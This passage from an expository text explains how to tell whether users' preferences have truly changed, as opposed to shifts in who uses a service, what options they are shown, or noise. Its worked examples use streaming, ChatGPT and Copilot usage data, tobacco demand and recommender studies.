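Recording more inputs often helps, but it reduces overlap and makes the weights harder to estimate. Some added inputs can also hide a change in preferences. If X includes what a viewer watched last month, someone who loses interest in documentaries soon has a history with few documentaries in it. Earlier data already includes similar viewers, so the model predicts this person's choices well. P(Y|X) stays the same, and the change in preference appears in the log as a change in inputs.

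Given overlap and sound weights, a positive test therefore shows that the recorded inputs alone can't explain the new behaviour, but it doesn't establish that preferences have changed.

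## When the people change rather than their preferences

A service can get a different average response because different people are using it. Population change means that the mix of users changes as people join, leave, or start using the service much more than others, whether or not any individual user's preferences change.

Suppose the streaming service has 1,000 users who all watch equally often. Half choose documentaries 40% of the time and half choose them 10% of the time, so the average is 25%. If 400 of the less interested half cancel, 500 users at 40% and 100 at 10% remain, and the average becomes

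(500 × 40% + 100 × 10%) / 600 = 35%

Documentaries now look far more popular. Nobody's taste has changed, and the service is actually streaming 16% fewer documentaries than before.

As with the departing enthusiasts in story (c), this is covariate shift if the log records each user's type and concept shift if it doesn't. In the first case, the less interested users' share of the inputs falls from 50% to 17%. In the second, users shown the same home page on the same evening choose a documentary 35% of the time instead of 25%. An unrecorded user type is easier to handle than an unrecorded mood, because most services can link a session to an account even without knowing what the account's owner likes.

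### The Kitagawa decomposition

Often the mix of users and their behaviour both change, and an analyst wants to know how much each contributed to the result. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to calculate this. Economists use a related method, named after Oaxaca and Blinder, that works with regressions instead of groups. Many authors now put all three names together, but *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (2023) warns that the two methods give the same answer only under special conditions. Kitagawa's version suits rates within groups, such as the documentary rates here.

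Let s be a group's share of users and r its documentary rate. Write Δ for the change from May to June and a bar for the average of the two months. The change in the overall rate R is then exactly

ΔR = Σ Δs · r̄ + Σ s̄ · Δr

where each sum runs over all groups. The terms with Δs give the part that comes from the changed mix, and the terms with Δr give the part that comes from changed rates.

Suppose enthusiasts fall from 60% of users to 30%, and their documentary rate falls from 40% to 25%. Everyone else stays at 10%. The overall rate drops from 28% to 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10% = 14.5%, a fall of 13.5 points. The two parts are

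- mix: −0.3 × 32.5 + 0.3 × 10 = −6.75 points
- rates: 0.45 × (−15) = −6.75 points

The split is even partly because Kitagawa's formula averages two calculations. Giesecke and Jann's *Decomposition methods* describes such methods as answering "what if" questions about populations, such as what one country's death rate would be with another country's age structure. If the service had kept its May mix but had June's rates, the overall rate would have been 19%, which attributes 9 points to the changed rates and the other 4.5 to the changed mix. With June's mix and May's rates, the overall rate would also have been 19%, but this attributes 9 points to the mix and 4.5 to the rates.

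None of these figures shows what caused the fall. Suppose the enthusiasts were two groups of equal size, devotees who chose documentaries 55% of the time and moderates who chose them 25% of the time, for an average of 40%. In June all the devotees left, and the same number of people with little interest in documentaries joined. The remaining enthusiasts then averaged 25%, and all the figures match the original example. The decomposition still attributes 6.75 points to changed rates, although nobody's rate changed. With three groups, it would correctly attribute all 13.5 points to the mix, but the analyst would have to know that the third group existed.

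The opposite error occurs if the service defines enthusiasts by what they watched that month, because a real loss of interest then appears as a change in the mix. Fixing each person's group in advance avoids this. A single cause can also change both the mix and people's preferences. If the service promotes thrillers all spring, some enthusiasts may cancel while others lose interest, and the formula will split the effect of the promotion between the two changes.

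### Comparing people with themselves

A service that has account identifiers can subtract each user's May rate from their June rate and average the differences. A paired t-test then checks whether that average is further from zero than chance would explain. In the example where 400 people cancelled, the 600 who stayed averaged 35% in both months, so the average difference is zero. The analyst doesn't need to know anyone's type, because the subtraction cancels out each user's fixed characteristics.

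Comparing the same people over time doesn't remove the effect of changes in their circumstances. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share them. Questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break. Comparing the same students in November and late December would show a steep drop in demand for homework help, but it would be odd to call that a change of preference.

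In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot to compare changes across the whole user base with changes in individual users. They studied people who used it between April and September 2024 but not in the previous three months. A language model sorted each conversation by purpose. In a sample of about 175,000 conversations, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. More complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. An analyst who saw only these figures might well conclude that people were learning to want more from the chatbot.

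The researchers also followed 11,905 individual users through about 813,000 conversations. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. People active on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in what they used the chatbot for. More active users showed some significant changes, but these were usually much smaller than those in the population, and a few went the opposite way. For example, the most active users did less open-ended exploring over time. Individual users' sentences became 6–10% longer, about a third of the increase in the whole population.

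Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that new users with different habits caused most of the overall trend. To check this, they grouped people active on one to four days by when they started. The later starters differed from the earlier ones in the same direction as the overall trend.

That check has a weakness, because the data end in September. Someone who started in April and stopped after four days was a light user, but someone who started in late September and had four active days by the end of the month may have become a heavy user later. Heavy users differed from light users from their first conversations onward, so the later group could look different even if the same kinds of people kept joining. The sampling could also have exaggerated the overall trend, because the April sample contained only newcomers, while the September sample also contained the heavy users who had stayed. In either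 case the mix of people changed, and the paired comparisons still indicate that individuals changed little on average.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. If a fifth of users switch from lookups to writing and another fifth do the reverse, the average change is zero, but a service that adapts to each user would be wrong about 40% of them.

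### Selective dropout

A within-person comparison includes only people who stay until the end. If they differ from those who leave, selective dropout biases the result.

Suppose 100 of the 500 documentary enthusiasts lose interest in documentaries and cancel within days. The 900 people who remain choose as they did before, so the within-person change is zero. The overall rate falls from 25% to 23.3%, and the analyst attributes the fall to population change. The population did change, but the 100 people left because their preferences had changed.

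In the example where 400 people cancelled, the log doesn't show what they would have chosen in June. If they would never have chosen a documentary, the original 1,000 users would have averaged 21%. If they would have chosen only documentaries, the average would have been 61%. Without an assumption about the leavers, the average change among the original users could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 36. More data on the stayers would not narrow this range. Analysts usually assume that leavers would have changed in the same way as similar people who stayed. A survey of people who cancel could test that assumption for those who answer.

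Dropout is a serious problem for studies of AI services. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used card payments to estimate that major AI providers keep 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. A year-long comparison of the same subscribers would therefore lose more than half of them. People on free plans may behave differently.

When users drop out, it can look as if behaviour has changed, as it did on Reddit. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than a billion comments and submissions from 2007 to 2014. Active users who had been on the site longer posted more each month, as if people became more involved over time. The researchers then grouped users who had joined in the same year by how long they eventually stayed. Those who stayed longest had posted more from the beginning, and their activity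 did not rise over time. The average had risen because less active users had left.

Comment length gave a different result. Between 2008 and 2014, the average comment became 14% shorter, but comments by people who had joined in 2008 became 16% longer. Comments by those who had joined in 2010 became 11% longer by 2014. The overall average fell because later joiners wrote shorter comments and greatly outnumbered the earlier ones, so the fall isn't evidence that Redditors were losing interest in long discussions. Comments became longer in every group with several years of data. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Dropout can't explain the rise within the groups, because people who wrote long comments tended to leave sooner.

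### Age, period and cohort

Even if nobody left, an analyst who found a steady change within users would still have trouble explaining it. People may change the longer they use a service, which is an age effect. On a platform, age usually means time since sign-up rather than years since birth. Something such as a new competitor may affect everyone on a particular date, which is a period effect. People who joined at different times may also differ, which is a cohort effect.

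The three are tied together by arithmetic, because a user's age on the platform, a, equals the current date, p, minus the sign-up date, c. Suppose each has a steady effect on the documentary rate:

rate = constant + αa + βp + γc

Since a − p + c is always zero, we can add any number k to α, subtract it from β and add it to γ without changing any predicted rate. So the data can't determine the three slopes, however many users there are.

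For example, suppose every monthly cohort starts with a documentary rate of 40% and loses one point a month. People may be tiring of documentaries the longer they subscribe, with no difference between cohorts and no effect of the date. Alternatively, documentaries may be getting worse, which lowers every user's rate by one point a month, while each new cohort's underlying rate is one point higher than the last's. Both explanations predict the same rate for every cohort in every month. The service would want to offer long-standing subscribers something else if the first is right, and to buy better documentaries if the second is.

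Following the same people gives only the sum α + β, because their time on the service and the calendar advance together. Comparing newcomers in different months gives only β + γ. To separate the effects, an analyst has to assume, for example, that successive cohorts are alike or that nothing relevant happened during the period. Outside information, such as evidence that the catalogue stayed the same, may support the assumption.

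The causes of sudden changes are easier to identify. If users who joined in different years all change in the same week, the cause is almost certainly something that happened that week, since an age effect would appear in each cohort at a different date. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses this idea to study how people practise on an online platform. People who joined after AI tools became widely available practised differently from earlier joiners. But among 1,712 users who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the study found no shift towards the later joiners' style at the release.

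A gradual shift over the following years would be harder to distinguish from an age effect, and the comparison leaves out anyone who quit when ChatGPT arrived. The cohorts may also differ because a different kind of person started joining, or because similar people formed different habits as a result of learning with AI at hand. The study favours the early-habits explanation, but people who changed their style before joining would produce the same pattern.

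### ChatGPT's growing use outside work

Changes in how people use ChatGPT seem to have come partly from existing users, unlike most of the changes on Copilot. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) gives the daily totals behind these percentages.

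| | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-work messages per day | 238 million | 1,911 million |
| Work messages per day | 213 million | 716 million |
| Non-work share | 53% | 73% |

Work messages more than tripled, so the falling share of work doesn't mean that people wanted less help with their jobs.

Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they had signed up and tracked each cohort's messages, so new users couldn't affect the figures for older cohorts. According to eDiscovery Today, the non-work share of messages rose within existing cohorts as well as among new users. The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) adds that later cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages than earlier ones, but that the differences were relatively small.

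If earlier users had stayed at 53%, new users would have needed a share above 73% to bring the average up to 73%, a gap of more than 20 points between the two groups. The relatively small differences between them therefore suggest that much of the change took place within the older cohorts.

However, a cohort's non-work share can rise even if each member's own share stays the same. Members who used ChatGPT mainly for work may have left, or those who used it mainly at home may have started sending more messages. The data also cover only consumer accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) cautions that leaving out business and education accounts understates use at work. Someone whose employer buys ChatGPT may move their spreadsheets to the office account and keep the personal one for recipes. Their consumer record would then shift away from work even though they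 still want help with both.

The reasons for growth within cohorts are also hard to separate. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes this growth to better models and to people discovering new uses. Better models are a period effect and discovery is largely an age effect, so the cohort trends alone can't show how much each contributed.

Using more recent figures from OpenAI, Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests. Chatterji and colleagues found a lower share at the start of their series and also at the end, when it was 27% in June 2025, so the two series probably measure work differently. We can't tell from an overall share whether new users arrived or existing users changed.

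OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes closer by comparing users with their own first weeks. It uses a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and a user who tries image generation once and dislikes it still counts as having broadened their use.

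The rise in messages is better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't state whether people who stop using ChatGPT count as zero or are left out of the average. If they are left out, dropout could produce the whole increase. Suppose half of new users send two messages a day and half send ten, for an average of six. If 43 of every 50 light users leave, the average among the remaining users rises 50%, to nine, even though no one sends more messages.

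The data end on 31 May 2026, so only people who signed up by the end of November 2025 could have reached six months, and they all reached that point in April or May. Their extra messages could therefore reflect growing familiarity with ChatGPT or something particular to that spring. Data on later sign-ups would help rule out a one-off event, but a steady improvement in the models would still look the same as growing familiarity.

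## When the options change rather than the tastes

The same users with the same tastes will choose differently when their options change. A shopper buys less coffee after the price doubles, and a viewer watches fewer documentaries when the home page lists fewer of them. For changes in price, economists use a revealed preference test, which checks whether one stable ranking could explain everything a person bought as prices and budgets changed.

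### One ranking or two

Suppose the streaming service charged per title rather than monthly. In May a customer rents four documentaries and one thriller, written (4,1). In June she rents one documentary and four thrillers, (1,4). Whether this shows that she has lost interest in documentaries depends on what the films cost.

| Price of a documentary and a thriller | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) |
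|---|---|---|
| £1 and £2 | £6 | £9 |
| £2 and £1 | £9 | £6 |

If documentaries cost £1 and thrillers £2 in May, and the prices were reversed in June, she spent £6 each month, and the other month's bundle would have cost £9. With £6 to spend, she could never have afforded the bundle she didn't choose, so her choices don't show how she ranks the two. Stable tastes are enough to explain why she rented more of whichever genre was cheaper. For example, if she values a bundle at √documentaries + √thrillers, then (4,1) is the best she can do with £6 in May and (1,4) is the best in June.

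If the prices are reversed, to £2 and £1 in May and £1 and £2 in June, no stable ranking fits both of her choices. In May she paid £9 for (4,1) when (1,4) cost £6. She could have bought (1,4) and spent the other £3 on more films, so if she prefers more films to fewer, she ranked (4,1) higher. In June she paid £9 for (1,4) when (4,1) cost £6, so by the same reasoning she ranked (1,4) higher.

With many goods and many months, a contradiction can run through a long chain of purchases. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out all such loops. If a chain of choices places bundle A at least as high as bundle B, the person must never have bought B when A was cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy this rule exactly when there are numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 for every period t such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

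u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (q_s − q_t)

Here q_t is the bundle bought in period t and p_t is the list of prices, so p_t · (q_s − q_t) is the extra cost of bundle s at period t's prices. u_t measures how good the bundle is, and λ_t measures how much an extra pound was worth in that period. In the first case, each month's alternative cost £3 more than the bundle she chose, so setting the two u's equal satisfies both inequalities. In the second case, each alternative cost £3 less, so June's bundle must be worth at least 3λ_May less than May's, and May's at least 3λ_June less than June's, which is impossible.

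Passing the test doesn't establish that tastes were stable. In the first case, the customer might have tired of documentaries in the same week they became expensive. The test also loses power when budgets grow quickly. If her budget had risen tenfold in June, she could have afforded May's bundle in June but not June's bundle in May, so no pair of choices could have conflicted, even if her tastes had changed.

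### The smallest change of taste that fits

When the test fails, an analyst may want to know how much tastes must have changed. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, write the value of a bundle in period t as

u_t(q) = v(q) + α_t q¹

The base utility v is the same in every period, q¹ is the quantity of one chosen good, and α_t is a taste shifter. A negative α_t means that each unit of the good is worth less to the person than under the base tastes. Tastes among the other goods don't change. The inequalities become

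v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t p_t · (q_s − q_t) − α_t (q¹_s − q¹_t)

with the further condition α_t ≤ λ_t p¹_t, which ensures that more of the good never lowers base utility. If every α_t is zero, these are Afriat's inequalities again.

A negative shifter affects choices as a tax would. The person behaves like someone with the base tastes who faces a "virtual price" of p¹_t − α_t/λ_t, so α_t/λ_t is the change in taste measured in money.

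In the second case above, the customer's May tastes are the base, and P is the virtual price of a documentary in June, when thrillers cost £2. The bundle (4,1) then costs 4P + 2 and (1,4) costs P + 8. The contradiction disappears if (4,1) costs more than (1,4), which requires P to be above £2. The real price was £1, so her taste for documentaries must have fallen by more than £1 a film.

The analyst could instead have let the taste for thrillers change. To explain her purchases, the analyst would then have to treat thrillers as if they cost less than £1 rather than £2. Her purchases are equally consistent with her tiring of documentaries and with her coming to love thrillers, so the analyst has to decide in advance which taste can change.

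With more periods, many series of taste shifters may fit the data. Adams and colleagues fix the first period's α at zero and choose the series with the smallest sum of squares. The person's tastes may have changed by more than this minimum. The procedure minimises α rather than α/λ, so the amount in money isn't necessarily the smallest that would fit.

### Tobacco in the UK, 1980–2000

Adams and colleagues used this method to ask whether the rising price of tobacco could explain the fall in British smoking. Their data came from the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 households a year. They used data from every second year from 1980 to 2000 and studied people who had been 25 to 35 in 1980. They split these people into those who had left school by 15, the legal minimum at the time, and those who had stayed longer. Within each group, they ranked people by the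 share of their budget spent on tobacco, and called the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles light, moderate and heavy smokers.

Growing budgets weaken the test, so the researchers estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to buy the previous survey year's bundle at the new prices. Tobacco's share of those budgets changed as follows.

| | Left school by 15, 1980 to 2000 | Stayed longer, 1980 to 2000 |
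|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% to 3.0% | 1.3% to 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% to 6.7% | 3.6% to 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% to 9.4% | 7.1% to 2.5% |

The price rise couldn't explain the fall in any of the six groups without some change of taste away from tobacco. But for heavy smokers who had left school early, the money value of that change was not significantly different from zero in several of the years.

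The two education groups had significantly different tastes among light and moderate smokers, but not among heavy smokers. Since the researchers measured all six groups against the same benchmark, the early leavers who smoked heavily in 1980, the difference partly reflects how much people valued tobacco to begin with. It doesn't establish that the better educated changed more. When the researchers also separated light drinkers from heavy drinkers, the difference was significant only for moderate smokers who drank little, from 1984 onward. Heavy smokers who also drank heavily changed very little, whatever their education.

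The survey questioned different households each year, so the study could not follow individuals and instead treats the person at the 65th percentile in 1980 and the person at the 65th percentile in 2000 as the same person. This is right only if price rises and changing tastes never altered the order of smokers within a group, an assumption the paper describes as "strong but not incredible". The researchers chose people over 25 to limit the number of new smokers, since fewer than 5% of smokers start after that age. But if many heavy smokers quit and moderate ones took their place in the ranking, the heavy smokers' tastes would seem steadier than they were.

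Even a perfect separation of price from taste would not explain why tastes changed. Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023), in *Price Isn't Everything*, point out that governments that raise taxes to discourage a product usually have to argue that people should consume less of it. A cigarette tax may therefore change smokers' minds as well as raise the price. The method would attribute the change of mind to taste, although the same law caused both effects.

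### Why a change in one taste can explain almost anything

Adams and colleagues also proved a theorem that limits what such a study can establish. If the quantity of the chosen good differs in every period, a change in the taste for that good alone can explain any set of prices and purchases.

The proof raises the good's virtual price until that good dominates the cost of every bundle. For example, if a customer rents a different number of documentaries each month and their virtual price is extremely high, she can't afford any bundle with more documentaries than she rented that month, and any bundle with fewer is cheaper. Each month's choice therefore ranks the bundle she chose above those with fewer documentaries, and her choices can't contradict each other because they all follow the same ranking by number of documentaries.

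The explanation can fail when this condition doesn't hold. If the customer rents two documentaries every month, and her purchases of thrillers and comedies conflict as (4,1) and (1,4) did, a change in her taste for documentaries can't explain the conflict, because it adds the same amount to the value of both bundles. When the quantity repeats in some periods, the explanation is still guaranteed to work if the choices among the other goods in those periods are consistent with one another.

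The evidence that tastes changed is that stable tastes fail to fit the tobacco data. That result depends on the estimated purchases, the assumption about smokers' ranks, and the assumption that nothing relevant about tobacco changed except its recorded price. The fact that a taste shifter fits the data adds no evidence, because it would have fitted almost any data.

Restricting how tastes can change makes the hypothesis easier to refute. In *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016) allow tastes to change only once, at an unknown date. A customer who made the conflicting May and June choices and then repeated both in July and August wouldn't fit, because any single date of change leaves a conflicting pair before or after it. They also developed a version for noisy data, in which small contradictions may be measurement errors.

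They applied the approach to online search and YouTube, where people have limited time and attention instead of a limited budget. In search, they hoped to detect changes such as responses to marketing and to events like disease outbreaks. But people who search for flu symptoms during an epidemic may not have developed a lasting interest in flu.

### Stable tastes and hidden prices

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) use a model to support their view that tastes are stable. In the model, people combine the goods they buy with their own time, knowledge and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music. Each thing they produce has a "shadow price", which is the value of the goods and time needed to produce one more unit.

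Someone who listens to a lot of good music learns to appreciate it. An hour of listening then yields more enjoyment, so the shadow price of enjoyment falls and the person consumes more of it. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill "consumption capital" and argue that the listener's taste for musical enjoyment has not changed.

Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use makes euphoria more expensive to produce. The user gets less euphoria but still takes more heroin if their demand for euphoria responds little to its cost, because each dose achieves less. Advertising changes what consumers believe they get from a product. If an advert convinces someone that a bottle of perfume provides twice as much prestige, the price of prestige halves even though the price of the bottle stays the same.

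The two arguments use nearly the same equation. Adams and colleagues show that a consumer whose taste for a good has changed behaves exactly like one with unchanged tastes who faces a different price for it and a correspondingly different budget. The customer who avoided £1 documentaries in June may have come to like them less. Or their full price to her, counting effort as well as money, may have risen above £2 each, perhaps because she was too tired in the evenings to follow them. An economist can explain any purchases that meet the theorem's condition by adjusting either tastes or hidden prices, so the purchases alone can't show which explanation is right.

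Stigler and Becker knew that their thesis could not be proved directly. They defended it as a research strategy and called unstable tastes "a convenient crutch" for an analysis that has stalled. An economist who has to find a changed price or income may discover something testable, whereas one who blames taste can stop looking. Their account does yield predictions, for example that a tax will do little to reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods. But if such a prediction fails, it counts against only one explanation based on hidden prices, and an economist can propose another while still assuming stable tastes.

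Philosophers have replied that a redescription can be possible without being true. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, treat a preference as a mental state that helps to cause choices. On this view, there is a fact about whether a preference has changed, even if the person's choices don't reveal it. They argue that some changes are fundamental and don't come from learning more about something the person already wanted. A child who wants to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer tax accountancy, and it would be strange to insist that only their information had changed.

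*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) draws finer distinctions. In the first model, only a person's information changes. In the second, their prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can their fundamental desires. A viewer might avoid documentaries because she read a bad review, came to distrust documentary makers, or stopped caring about history. Her viewing record could be the same in all three cases.

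Fixed tastes can sometimes explain people's choices even when a model assumes that their tastes change. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies people who plan their consumption and whose tastes will change over time. Some ignore the change when they plan, and others anticipate it. The paper gives conditions under which both kinds of planner make the same plan, which unchanging tastes would also produce.

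A streaming service needs to know what would reverse a change in viewing more than whether to call it a change in preferences. If documentaries became harder to find in the app, better search should bring viewers back. If a viewer has spent months on thrillers and lost patience with slow films, Stigler and Becker would say that the price of enjoying a documentary had risen for her. But she would now generally rank thrillers higher, and changing the app would not quickly restore her old ranking. If preferences are lasting dispositions to rank options, hers have changed. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the hidden price itself, such as how long it takes to find a documentary in the app.

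### Options shown as a budget

Subscribers to a real streaming service pay nothing extra for each film, so there are no prices to compare. Instead, the options on the screen limit their choices as a budget would. A viewer might pick a documentary in May from a screen that also shows a thriller, then pick the thriller in June when no documentary is on the screen. A stable ranking explains both choices, and they conflict only if she noticed both options each time. The screen is a softer limit than a budget because she could still have searched for a documentary in June, but searching takes effort and requires her to know what to look for.

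A change in exposure can reproduce the fall in the weekday documentary rate in story (b), from 40% to 25%. The rate is the product of two others:

P(chosen) = P(seen) × P(chosen | seen)

If a service offers viewers a documentary in 80% of weekday sessions in May and 50% in June, and they choose it half the time it is offered, the share of sessions in which they choose a documentary falls from 40% to 25% with no change of taste. The share also falls to about 25% if the service offers one in 80% of sessions in both months but viewers choose it 31% of the time in June instead of 50%. Without a record of what viewers were offered, an analyst can't tell the two cases apart.

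The same problem arises with each film a viewer didn't click. Many recommenders treat the missing click as a sign of dislike, but there are thousands of titles available, and the viewer will never have come across most of them. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) treats whether a user saw an item as a hidden variable. The model starts with a prior probability that the user saw the item. If they saw it, their tastes determine whether they click. If they didn't, there is no click. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating who saw which items and estimating users' tastes.

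A simplified version with click probabilities shows the effect. Suppose a listener has an even chance of having seen any given song. She would click on 80% of the Radiohead songs she saw and 10% of the jazz. If she didn't click on a Radiohead song, the probability that she saw it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

For a jazz song, the same calculation gives 47%. The model therefore treats the missing jazz click as stronger evidence of dislike than the missing Radiohead click, which probably means she never came across the song.

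This is sensible for recommending music, but it can hide a change of taste. If the listener no longer likes Radiohead and ignores their new album, the model will at first estimate that she probably hasn't seen it. Liang and colleagues can improve the estimates with outside information, such as location. A New Yorker has probably never come across most restaurants in Las Vegas, so not visiting them isn't informative about their tastes. The method matched or beat the leading alternative on music listening, research papers, bookmarks and visits to venues. Those results are about predicting clicks and visits, though, and don't establish that the inferred exposures were correct.

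### Randomised prominence at Netflix

Logging what appears on the screen makes it much easier to tell whether users' options or their tastes have changed, but recommenders show documentaries mainly to people who are likely to watch them. If those people watch more documentaries than others do, the cause may be the recommendation or the tastes that led to it.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) separates users' tastes from the effect of recommendations at Netflix. It models the daily choices of about two million American users among some 7,000 titles over 35 days. In the model, a title's appeal to a user is the sum of the user's taste for it, a bonus for being recommended, and chance. The bonus depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner, among the top 25 recommendations or among the top 100.

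The main estimates come from everyday variation in what Netflix recommends, not from a controlled experiment. Netflix introduces some of this variation deliberately to learn from it. The researchers assume that the variation is as good as random once they account for the information the recommender uses. To check the model, they ran a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, Netflix made one category, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent and showed fewer titles from outside it. Random assignment gives the groups the same tastes on average, so differences in what they watched must come from what Netflix showed them.

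The researchers compared the model's predicted "diversion ratios" with those from the experiment. These ratios measure where viewing goes when some titles become less prominent. If thrillers lose ten viewers because fewer are shown, and a documentary gains three, the diversion to that documentary is 30%. The predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental ones and explained 73% of their variation. The researchers also got similar recommendation bonuses when they fitted the model directly to data from some of the experiments. Both results support the assumption behind the main estimates.

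Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they will watch it, so a promotion could easily look like a surge of interest in a monitor that counts only views. The researchers also compared users to whom Netflix recommended a title with average users who didn't get the recommendation. On average across recommended titles, 51.3% of the difference in viewing arose because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% was the effect a recommendation has on anyone, and 41.9% was the additional effect on the people Netflix had picked. Almost half of the apparent difference in taste would therefore disappear without the recommendations.

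The study also simulated other ways of choosing recommendations while keeping the rest of the model the same. If Netflix showed everyone the most popular titles, viewing would fall by 12%, and a standard index of viewing concentration would rise by 42.5%. An analyst who didn't know about the switch might conclude that people were losing interest in Netflix and that their tastes were converging.

The model has limits as a detector of changing preferences. It estimates each user's current taste from what they have watched, so a recommendation that leads someone to watch a thriller also changes the estimate of their taste. That change could reflect a real shift in taste or only the effect of one evening's promotion. The recommendation bonus is also the same for all users, so the model cannot separately represent someone who starts to trust recommendations more. Finally, the experiment measured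 choices while prominence was altered, but detecting a lasting effect on tastes would require measuring choices after prominence returned to normal.

A service could adapt the design to compare two periods by showing a documentary in third place in 500 randomly chosen weekday sessions each month, whatever the recommender would have done. If viewers choose it half the time in both May and June, lower exposure probably explains the overall fall. If the rate drops from 50% to 31%, the gap is about six standard errors, and how often documentaries appear can't explain it. The service would also have to keep the surrounding titles comparable, because a documentary does worse next to a hit thriller. Even then, the drop might come from unrecorded circumstances, such as children being home for the holidays.

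### Fitting "preference shifts" to interactions alone

Some recommenders are designed for changing preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) divide each user's history into periods. In their model, a user's preferences in each period depend on their preferences in the previous period and on hidden factors such as a pregnancy or a major news event. These preferences determine which items the user interacts with. The researchers estimate the hidden factors and the preferences from the interactions alone.

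They tested the model on Yelp restaurant reviews and on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, fitting it to the earlier part of each user's history and predicting the last tenth. On a standard measure of how many later interactions appeared among the top ten recommendations, it beat the best alternative by 19% on Yelp, 28% on books and 27% on electronics. These gains are substantial, and the model may be enough for a shop that only needs to predict next month's sales.

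But the model has no variable for what users saw, and it treats every item a user didn't interact with as one they didn't like. If Amazon promoted cookery books in spring and crime novels in summer, purchases would move from one to the other, and the model could represent the move only as a change in preference. Better predictions don't rule this out, since a promotion that runs into the test period makes crime novels a good guess whether or not anyone's taste has changed. A taste shifter that can take a new value in every period can also absorb changes that have nothing to do with taste.

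Wang and colleagues also leave out any effect of past interactions on present preferences, because they consider it relatively weak and hard to infer from interactions alone. If promoting crime novels for months had given readers a real taste for them, the model would attribute that taste to the readers' earlier preferences and to hidden factors such as a pregnancy or the news.

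## When the signal changes: chance, passing context and rating standards

The same person can see the same options twice and respond differently even though their preferences haven't changed. They may be nearly indifferent and pick at random, or be choosing for a different occasion. They may now rate more strictly, or avoid clicking on something they like because they don't want to be shown too much of it.

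### Answers that flip by chance

A service can measure how much people's answers vary by chance by asking the same question twice within a few days, before their preferences have had much time to change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases, rising to 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and falling to 59% where they had called it "slightly better". They could also rate the two answers "about the same", so some of the disagreements may have been switches to a tie.

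An analyst has to allow for this noise when estimating how many people have changed. Suppose 20% of two-way choices flip in a retest after a few days, when nobody has changed, and 26% flip after six months. Subtracting one from the other gives 6%, which is too low. People whose preference has reversed also make slips, and a slip can make them repeat their old answer. A person with a stable preference flips when exactly one of the two answers is a slip, which happens 20% of the time. A person whose preference has reversed flips in all other cases, or 80% of the time. If c is the share of people who changed, then

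0.26 = 0.20 × (1 − c) + 0.80 × c

so c = 0.06/0.60 = 10%.

This assumes that everyone who changed now prefers the other option. If they had become indifferent instead, they would flip half the time, and the same figures would imply that 20% had changed. The estimate also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 people in each retest, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. With 75 choices in each, the interval would include zero.

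The estimate also doesn't identify who changed. People whose preference reversed make up only 8 points of the 26% who flipped, so someone who flipped has a 31% chance of having changed. If they give the new answer again when asked a third time, the chance rises only to 44%, because their first answer may have been a mistake. An extra answer from before the change would help just as much.

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) had a much longer gap between tests. It studied computer scientists using an AI tool that writes reports on research literature. For each query, the tool proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and users selected the ones they wanted. Five months later, 18 of them relabelled four of their old queries each. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to selected and rejected actions. A perfect match scores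 1, and random guessing about 0.5 on these data. The users' new choices matched their old ones with a score of 0.672. GPT-5 predicted the same old choices from each person's selection history, scoring 0.664.

GPT-5 therefore predicted people's choices about as well as their own later answers did. It could still have done better, because it made many errors on some of the most consistent users. Individual consistency ranged from 0.434 to 0.945, though each person repeated only about 32 choices, so part of that range is probably due to chance.

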